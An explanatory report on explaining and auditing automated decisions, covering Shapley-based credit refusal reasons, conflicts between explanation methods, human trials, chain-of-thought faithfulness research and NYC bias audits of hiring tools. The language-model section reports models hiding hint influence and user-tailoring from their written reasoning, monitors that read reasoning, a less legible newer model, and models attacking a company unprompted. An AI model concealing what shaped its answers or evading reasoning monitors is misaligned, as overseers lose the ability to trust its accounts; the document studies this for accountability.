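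A lender that builds its own model has to produce the reasons itself. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, set out a procedure for this at the US bank Wells Fargo. The lender picks an approved applicant as the reference, divides the difference between that applicant's score and the rejected applicant's score among the features with the Shapley formula, and reports the features with the largest adverse shares. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), which reconstructs the procedure, describes how the lender groups related features into one factor before the calculation, so that several measures of credit history, for example, become a single reason that an applicant can understand.

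The applicant then reads a phrase such as "length of employment", "no credit file" or "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", all from the sample form for Regulation B. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) notes that neither the regulation nor the statutes clearly define which reasons count as the "principal" ones that a lender must give.

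In the loan example, the notice would mention only debt. History would not appear because its Shapley value is positive, even though it made the difference between approval and refusal. The applicant would have no reason to check her history, even if the lender had mixed it up with someone else's.

Lenders can avoid this problem by using a model whose output can move in only one direction as a given feature increases, as Nair and colleagues did with a neural network. In such a model, a longer history cannot add points for one applicant and take them away from another, so whether it helped does not depend on the order used. However, the model can't use a pattern like the one in the example, even if the pattern is real.

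### How much depends on the comparison

Every Shapley value depends on the reference applicant. If the lender had chosen one with the same history as the refused applicant, history's share would have been zero and debt's share would have changed from −17.5 to −20 points.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found that the choice of comparison group can change the main reason for a refusal, even when the applicant and the model stay the same. Their simulated applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a payment and was using 53 percent of her available credit. When they compared her with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the missed payment accounted for the largest part of the gap. When they compared her with people who had passed despite payment records more like hers, and who used 27 percent of their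 credit on average, her credit use became the largest factor.

A lender could defend either choice. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the official interpretations of Regulation B describe comparisons with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and comparisons with all applicants. Nair and colleagues list further options. Lenders commonly use a reference with the best or nearly the best value on every feature, but Nair and colleagues think typical values would arguably be more reasonable. The nearest approved point would help the applicant most, since it shows the smallest change she needs to make, but that point differs from person to person, which makes it harder to explain to customers. A lender could also pick whichever reference produced the least embarrassing reasons, and the refused applicant would have no way to tell.

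### When methods disagree

LIME's explanation showed the applicant's history counting against her, while SHAP's showed it counting in her favor. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) reports that 84 percent of the data scientists interviewed ran into such conflicts in their daily work. They had no principled way to decide which explanation was right, and the paper suggests that the field might need new methods built on common principles.

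*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), a paper written partly at Arthur, suggests training models so that explanation methods agree about them. The developer decides how much agreement to aim for, alongside accuracy. This could help if it makes the model simpler near each case, leaving the methods less to disagree about. But explanations that agree may still not be faithful to the model, since two methods can be wrong in the same way.

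Explanation methods also disagree when features carry overlapping information. Suppose two fields in a credit file record the same missed payment. A test that removes one field at a time finds that neither matters, because the other still supplies the information. Shapley's averaging instead splits the missed payment's effect on the score equally between the two fields. Sudjianto and Burakov use a similar example and recommend treating linked fields, such as a card's balance, its limit and the share of the limit in use, as a single feature.

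Overlap between inputs also makes rankings unstable when a lender retrains its model. One version may rely mostly on a borrower's balance and another, equally accurate, mostly on the share of the credit limit in use. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when inputs are correlated, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If a lender wants a ranking faithful to the model it uses, the leading reason may change at the next update, even if applicants and accuracy stay the same.

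### An impossibility theorem

The refused applicant might treat her Shapley values as advice, paying off some debt because debt has a large negative value and leaving her history alone because it has a positive one. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of inference can be no better than guessing.

An applicant cannot tell from a SHAP value whether a raise would improve her score. Suppose a model uses only income, and gives 50 points at the reference income of $30,000 and 60 points at her income of $50,000. SHAP assigns her income a value of +10. Because this value depends only on those two scores, it is the same whether the score is still rising at $50,000 or peaked at $45,000 and is now falling.

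The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose somebody wants to know which of two ways a model behaves near a case, such as whether the score rises or falls with income, and has only the attribution to go on. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for either behavior, and for any attribution value at all, there is a model that has both. So for any rule she might use to decide, in the worst case

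(chance of recognizing a rising model) + (chance of recognizing a falling model) ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves 1.

The result holds under three conditions:

- The attribution method is "complete", which means its values add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the reference cases. It is also "linear": if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, another common method for neural networks. LIME is outside the theorem.
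- The feature can vary around the case in question, and at least some of the reference cases lie beyond the range that the question is about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior near the case with bends elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition and linear models don't.

The worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. For 20 test cases from each, they used each explanation method to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They changed each feature by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the simple slope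 of the output did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing.

Despite the theorem, the Shapley values in the loan example correctly divide the gap between two scores, which is what Nair and colleagues use them for. They become misleading when someone reads them as a forecast of what a change would do. To find that out, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether small changes to a group of ten features matter, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly. In the loan example, a single run with a different history would have been enough. A lender can do this easily, but the applicant can't unless the lender lets her query the model.

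### Models that people can read from the start

Rudin argues that these methods address the wrong problem. If an explanation matched the model in every case, the lender could use the explanation instead of the model. So an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether theirs is wrong. The lender also ends up with two things that can fail, the model and its explanation.

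She adds that many models usually have about the same accuracy on a given dataset. If there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple enough to read, and a developer who looks for it will lose little or no accuracy. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, says that most people who use machine learning never look for one. The field developed around tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where an occasional mistake does little harm. The paper's example of a high-stakes mistake comes from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the US government's air quality index with another company's proprietary model.

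The loan example supports her. If the model added up points for income, debt and history, the order would make no difference, LIME and SHAP would agree, and changing the history would move the score by exactly the amount in the explanation. But even with a readable model, the principal reasons would depend on which reference the lender chose to compare the refused applicant with. Nair and colleagues show that a feature's share in such a model is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value.

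The usual reply is that complex models are more accurate. Lundberg and Lee assume this, writing that on large modern datasets the highest accuracy often comes from models that even experts struggle to interpret. Rudin has fairly strong evidence that the difference is small for tables of facts about people. The reply is more convincing for images, sound and text. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so nobody can write a short list of rules about pixels that recognizes a tumor. Rudin's answer is a kind of neural network that compares parts of a picture with examples from its training data and shows the user which ones it matched. A radiologist can then see what the network compared, but not why it treated two patches as alike.

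The attribution methods also did worst on images in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues. A hospital that reads scans is therefore more justified than a lender in using a black box, but the methods for explaining it work less well.

### Trials with people

A faithful explanation may still not help anyone make a better decision. To test whether it does, researchers compare the decisions people make when given the same AI advice with and without an explanation. This comparison matters most when the advice is wrong.

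University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from their symptoms, test results and chest x-rays. Each clinician judged two patients without AI help and six with an AI model's ratings. The researchers used a reasonably accurate model for three of the six and deliberately biased models for the other three, for example one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the x-ray that had influenced the model most.

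Working alone, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time.

| | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps for the biased models revealed the bias by highlighting things like low bone density instead of the lungs. Yet clinicians who saw them did only 2.3 points better than those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit. But even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done worse with the biased model than with no AI. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap means as well as what it shows.

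In a study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, none of eight versions of Shapley values reliably improved people's accuracy in reviewing cases, although Shapley values might be expected to suit the tables that scoring models use better than vague heatmaps do. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews. They saw the model's score either alone or with one of the eight versions, which differed in what they substituted for a missing feature. Three versions clearly raised people's confidence, increasing the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50 to 60 percent. Common technical measures of explanation quality, such as how concentrated the scores were on a few features, did not predict which explanations people found clear. The accuracy estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small gain, but the finding of more confidence without better decisions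 is telling because it came from a company in this business.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, used a task closer to the loan example. They had 288 members of the public judge eight loan applications each, with no AI, with AI advice alone, or with AI advice and one of four types of explanation. Feature scores did not significantly improve accuracy by the strict standard the researchers had set. Counterfactuals looked more promising in a later analysis, even though participants found them harder to understand. But that analysis suggests both that counterfactuals made people more likely to follow correct advice and that they lowered accuracy when the advice was correct. These findings are hard to reconcile, because people who follow correct advice give accurate answers, so the experiment would need to be repeated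 before anyone relied on the analysis.

Two trials found that explanations made people follow the AI more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. When the advice was wrong, people overruled it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, which is not a significant difference. The paper warns against concluding that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people estimated prices with the help of an AI system. Counterfactuals that gave a range of values improved their understanding more than feature scores did, and were the only explanations that clearly beat having none. They also made people rely on the system more, which is an advantage only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

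Studies disagree on whether explanations help clinicians make better decisions. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, includes 13 studies that measured performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time without AI, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, and part of it may have come from practice, because the surgeons went through the three conditions in that order.

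Some studies report that explanations helped people catch mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites one in which clinicians who were given explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, members of the public read radiology reports with the help of an AI model. In some cases where the reader and the model were both wrong, the reader switched to the right answer after seeing the model's explanation for its wrong one. The explanation seems to have made people reconsider their judgment. Reconsidering may be easier with a written report, where the reader can check the highlighted passage, than with a heatmap of an x-ray or a bar chart of a credit score.

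In all of these trials, participants judged somebody else's case or read a document. None tested whether the reasons on a lender's refusal notice helped rejected applicants find an error in their file or get approved next time.

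## The reasons language models give for their own answers

Language models can explain their answers in words, which scoring models cannot do. If a loan officer asks a chatbot why it advised refusing an applicant, it will name the applicant's debt or income. This explanation is easier to read than a table of Shapley values, but it has a weaker basis because the chatbot is only writing more text, without measuring the model as LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations do.

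### Reasons written before and after the answer

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, it runs the text so far through its layers and picks a likely continuation. When a user asks it to explain an answer, it writes the explanation the same way, continuing a text that now includes the answer and the user's question. Training has made it good at writing the kind of explanation a person would give, but nothing in this process requires the explanation to match the computation that produced the answer.

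*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers could compare a model's explanation with its computation. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table for sums of "something near 36" and "something near 60", while other parts did more ordinary addition. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn at school.

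Many models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because the model uses it as input when writing the rest. To find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, a model may write that 25 + 144 = 169, that the third side is therefore 13 cm, and that the perimeter is 30 cm. If the model could not have reached 30 without first writing 13, the line giving 13 cm is part of the calculation.

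Even so, the text is only a partial record. The model does many computations in parallel for each token, and a line of prose can describe only a few of them. In an earlier version of their paper, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a model that still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after someone deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning. The model may have memorized the answer or have several ways of reaching it. A model can also keep writing after it has settled on an answer, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) calls "performative" reasoning. Researchers can test whether the text matters by inserting an error and checking whether it carries through to the rest. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this method and concludes that the role of the text depends on how hard the task is.

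Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* gives some reason to expect the words in a model's explanation to mean what they appear to mean. Models learn from human writing, so they should use words roughly as people do, unless later training pushes them strongly toward something else.

### The hint test

Researchers usually don't know the true reason for a model's answer, so they supply one. Suppose a researcher has 500 four-option multiple-choice questions that a model normally answers correctly. She asks them again with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is wrong. If the model switches to C, the hint is probably the reason, and she checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. The results below are invented and cover two models.

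| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 500 |
| Switched to the hinted answer | 120 | 20 |
| Of those, reasoning mentions the hint | 48 | 4 |
| Faithfulness rate | 48/120 = 40% | 4/20 = 20% |
| Switched without mentioning the hint | 72 (14.4% of all questions) | 16 (3.2%) |

The faithfulness rate covers only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer, because on the others there was no such influence for the reasoning to report. Model B has a lower rate than Model A, but B's users would encounter unreported influence less often because hints rarely change B's answers.

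Some of the switches may be accidental, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. If model A also switched to one of the two other wrong options on 10 questions, then about 5 of its 120 switches to the hinted option would probably have happened without the hint. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions, which make such coincidences less likely.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

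Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of the test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one variant, they gave models worked examples in which the right answer always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and argued for whichever answer the model had chosen.

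Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tested two models that write long reasoning before they answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint had changed the answer in the study, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent of the time for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

Young then tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged it in 69.7 percent of them. Across models, the rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 79.4 percent for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5 percent for hints stating that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

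DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, nearly double its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that his judge, a language model, accepted more as an acknowledgment. A second method of judging, which searched for key phrases and referred unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent. For the professor hint, the first method gave 53.9 percent and the second 97.3 percent. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and a change from one year to the next may reflect the judge or the hints as much as the models.

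A hint in the question is also easier to notice than many of the things that influence a model in practice. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models evidence of a user's views, then asked for an opinion on a related topic, such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The evidence was either in the user's message or in something the model retrieved with a tool, such as the user's emails. When the answer followed the user's views, all 15 models were less likely to acknowledge tailoring it if the evidence came through a tool than if it was in the message. They were also less likely to acknowledge it if they had to infer the views from raw material than if a summary stated them. Unacknowledged tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tools. This is a problem for agents, which do much of their work from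 retrieved documents.

Telling the models to name the source of everything that shaped their answers narrowed the gap in unacknowledged tailoring between messages and tools in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the instruction made unacknowledged tailoring more common when the evidence was in the user's message.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This was tested with a second model, which reads the reasoning and is used to detect, for instance, whether a hint changed the answer. The second model did worse with Astra mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none. In one test, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning gave "an independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers,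 however, cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did.

### Does written reasoning count as an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a model's chain of thought does not explain its answer unless someone has checked it. They consider an explanation faithful if the conclusion depends on the stated steps and no important cause is left out. They also require the reasoning to be sound. A model that switches to a hinted answer and then argues for it without mentioning the hint leaves out at least one important cause. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods base a method or safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning is faithful. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did so.

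Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an incomplete account is different from a false one. They ran the hint test on three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80 percent of the changed answers came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. When they replaced that reasoning with three dots, more than 20 percent of the answers changed in many of their settings, so the reasoning had affected some answers even though it was incomplete.

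They also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50 percent. When the hint was in the question's metadata, extra attempts made little difference. Some omissions therefore seem to come from brevity and others from something more systematic. Both kinds matter to users, who normally read one explanation rather than 16.

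METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tests whether a model's written reasoning contains enough evidence to show what the model is doing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave three models math problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues had to be worked out first, such as an email saying that the answer was 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser. In 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without written steps, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for using it.

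METR's standard is looser than the hint test's. A model could write that it had dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2 and still pass, as long as it showed the remaining steps. That may be good enough for someone watching for misconduct, but it would mislead a user who wanted to know where the answer came from.

METR also had a second model read the reasoning and answers, without the clues, and judge whether the first model had used a clue. The second model caught 99.3 percent of the answers that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of honest solutions. If cheating were rare, most of the flagged answers would be honest. For example, if a model used a forbidden clue in 100 of 100,000 answers, the second model would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 3,800 honest answers.

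Gema and colleagues had less success with a similar monitor for detecting answers tailored to a user's views. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on AUROC, a measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. Including the reasoning as well as the answers raised the score by at most 0.02. This is probably because the tasks differ. A correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without any working, but a model can slant an opinion without writing any steps, and the result looks like any other opinion.

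The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues want developers to keep using written reasoning for monitoring, and METR warns against taking it at face value. Written reasoning has already helped in at least one investigation. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone instructing them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Fortune that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*).

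METR's argument depends on what a model can do without writing anything down, and OpenAI's system card says that Astra can do far more this way than earlier models could. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, cited in the card, suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Astra also uses a design called recurrent depth, in which part of the network feeds its output back into itself several times before the model writes a token. According to Kahn, OpenAI's researchers say they limited its use to keep the reasoning readable. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a forum post from September 2026, argues that in some versions of this design, long reasoning would not have to pass through the text. METR tested models from 2025, so its figures may be too optimistic for newer ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)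 for Astra says that the results underscore the need for ways of auditing models that go beyond reading their reasoning.

### What a reader can infer, and what products show

A stated reason is best treated as a testable prediction, as *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes. If a chatbot advises refusing a loan and gives the applicant's debt as the reason, the loan officer can lower the debt in the application and ask again, preferably several times in fresh conversations. If the chatbot still advises refusal, debt was not decisive. A lender that copied the chatbot's reason onto a refusal notice without this check could give the wrong reason and break Regulation B.

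If the reasoning mentions something the model shouldn't have used, such as the applicant's nationality, an assessor has good grounds to investigate, but the assessor learns very little if it doesn't. Contradictions are also informative. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which models answered yes when asked whether X is greater than Y and also when asked whether Y is greater than X, so at least one of the supporting arguments had to be wrong.

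An argument can also be worth reading if it played no part in producing the answer. Anyone can check the arithmetic for the triangle, and it proves that the perimeter is 30 cm however the model got there. This works for mathematics and for claims a reader can look up, but not for a judgment such as whether an applicant is a good risk, because someone can make a plausible case either way.

Users often do not see the reasoning itself. *What Is Reasoning* explains that it is ordinary text, which software separates from the answer using markers that the model writes. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) records that OpenAI kept the full reasoning hidden when it released o1, its first model of this kind, in September 2024. By mid-2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were showing users of their newest models a summary written by a model. One commercial reason for hiding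 the full text is that competitors can use it to train their own models.

The final answer can omit much of what appears in the reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 percent of cases and the final answer in about 28.6 percent. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A summary of the reasoning may keep some of what the answer omits, but it can also leave out an important line, and rates measured on the full reasoning do not apply to summaries.

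An assessor therefore needs the full text, which the developer may not provide. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing. It measured how often Astra wrote that it might be in a test, but it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare the result with the older GPT-5.5 instead.

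## Testing a system from the outside

An assessor who cannot see a model's reasoning can still run the model many times and count what comes out. The work has four steps:

1. Choose a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "this model approves men and women at similar rates".
2. Collect a sample of cases, either records of past decisions or inputs written for the test.
3. Compare the outputs with a criterion, such as a list of correct answers or a limit on how far two rates may differ.
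4. Work out how far the result could be off because of the luck of the sample.

In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) adds that strong audits specify the questions they covered, the thresholds they used and where the data fell short. A company that dislikes the result then has fewer grounds to dispute it.

### Error bars

Suppose an assessor finds that a lender's model approves 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women. The impact ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher one, is 50/60, or 0.83. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by US employment regulators, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact" on the group with the lower rate. If the assessor applied that rule to lending, this model would pass.

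The ratio is 0.83 whether the assessor looked at 200 applications or 4,000, but the larger sample is much better evidence. For a gap between two rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ cases, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

| Cases per group | Gap in approval rates | 95 percent range for the impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points, plus or minus 14 | 0.65 to 1.07 |
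| 400 | 10 points, plus or minus 7 | 0.73 to 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 10 points, plus or minus 3 | 0.79 to 0.88 |

With 100 cases per group, the model might really approve both groups equally often, or women more often. With 2,000 per group, it almost certainly approves men more often, but the true ratio could still be slightly below 0.8. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) count a gap as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is too large to attribute to chance. They take this standard from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. Approval rates of 60 and 50 percent have a ratio of 0.83, so they would never count as adverse impact under this standard, however many cases the assessor collected.

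An assessor needs a different calculation when a test finds no failures. Suppose a chatbot answers 3,000 test questions and never gives dangerous advice. If its true failure rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of 3,000 safe answers in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The assessor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1 percent. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. But if people use the chatbot a million times a day, a rate of 0.1 percent means 1,000 failures a day. To rule out more than one a day with the same confidence, the assessor would need about three million tests without a failure.

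Even then, the bound holds only if the tests are independent of each other and resemble real use. An assessor who asks 30 questions 100 times each has also run 3,000 tests. But if the chatbot answers each question in much the same way every time, those tests provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the bound rises to about 10 percent.

### Who runs the tests, and what the client gets

Bias auditors compare how a system treats different groups of people. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group had each produced 20 percent of the bias audit reports published under New York City's law on hiring tools, and BABL AI 16 percent. The client gets a short report with tables of rates and ratios, which it can post on its website. Some auditors add a verdict, such as "passed", or color the results green, yellow and red.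 Eticas, another auditor, has built software that automates much of the work, as its founder and lead data scientist describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025).

Evaluation organizations such as METR and Apollo Research work mostly for developers, often before a model's release. The client gets examples of worrying behavior and the model's success rates on a set of tasks.

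Red-teaming firms try to make a system fail, then give the client a list of the attacks that worked, usually with a judgment of how serious each one is and advice on how to fix it. The attackers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, so the results are not failure rates. If a red team breaks a chatbot 12 times in a week, the client knows that 12 weaknesses exist but not how often ordinary users will run into them. If the team finds nothing, the 3-divided-by-n rule doesn't apply, because the attacks it tried were not a random sample.

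### New York City's Local Law 144

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. Employers must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

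The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool, as the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. Publicity is meant to push employers toward fairer tools.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The city's rules include a made-up example with 2,571 applicants, from which these four groups come:

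| Group (none Hispanic or Latino) | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

A check for ratios below 0.8 would flag only the Native American women, but a gap as large as theirs could easily arise by chance in a group of 17. If the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90. The check would miss the gap between Black and white men, which is unlikely to have arisen by chance, because the ratio for Black men is just above 0.8. If the tool had selected one fewer Black man, that ratio would have been 0.797.

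The published summary doesn't have to include a margin of error, although a reader can calculate one from the numbers of applicants. The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, such as the 17 women. This avoids reporting ratios that mean little, but members of small groups may never learn how the tool treats people like them.

Some tools give each candidate a score instead of selecting anyone. The auditor then calculates the share of each group that scored above the median, and divides those shares in the same way. This method can miss a large difference between groups among the top candidates. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers and 140 of them are men, then 14 percent of the men and 6 percent of the women get an interview,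 a ratio of 0.43. The audit's ratio of 1 would still be correct, because the audit doesn't test the employer's cutoff.

### Data from other employers

An auditor under Local Law 144 usually works from records of a tool's past decisions, supplied by the employer or the tool's vendor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law leaves the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Several employers that use the same tool may pool their records in one audit, even if they hire for different kinds of work. An employer using the tool for the first time can rely on an audit that contains none of its own data.

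Bommasani and colleagues show that pooling results across positions can hide adverse impact in individual ones. They obtained records from pymetrics, which screens job applicants using online games, covering about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then examined each position for which at least 30 applicants had given their race. They found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6 percent of these positions, and those with adverse impact had received more than a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

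This can happen because high rates in some jobs cancel out low rates in others. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but could still recommend equal shares of men and women overall. Testing hundreds of positions separately will turn up some gaps that arose by chance, so the researchers used a stricter test of significance. Without it, the figure would have been 17.6 percent.

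They recommend that auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position, and note that the city's guidance does not address the difference between pooled and separate ratios. An employer that wants to understand its own hiring should ask the auditor for separate results, at least for positions with enough applicants.

### What employers published

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In the fall of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

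The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may have decided the law does not cover the way they use them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same tool slightly differently, and only one of them will need an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that replied to their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

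The published audits probably overrepresent good results. Only 9 of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a related study said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, since the city can fine them at most about $550,000 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more.

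Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find, and had 116 by November 2024. Of these, 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a single audit can contain 20 or more ratios, and only one has to be low for the audit to count toward the 53 percent. Some of the low ratios may also be due to chance, as with the 17 women in the city's example.

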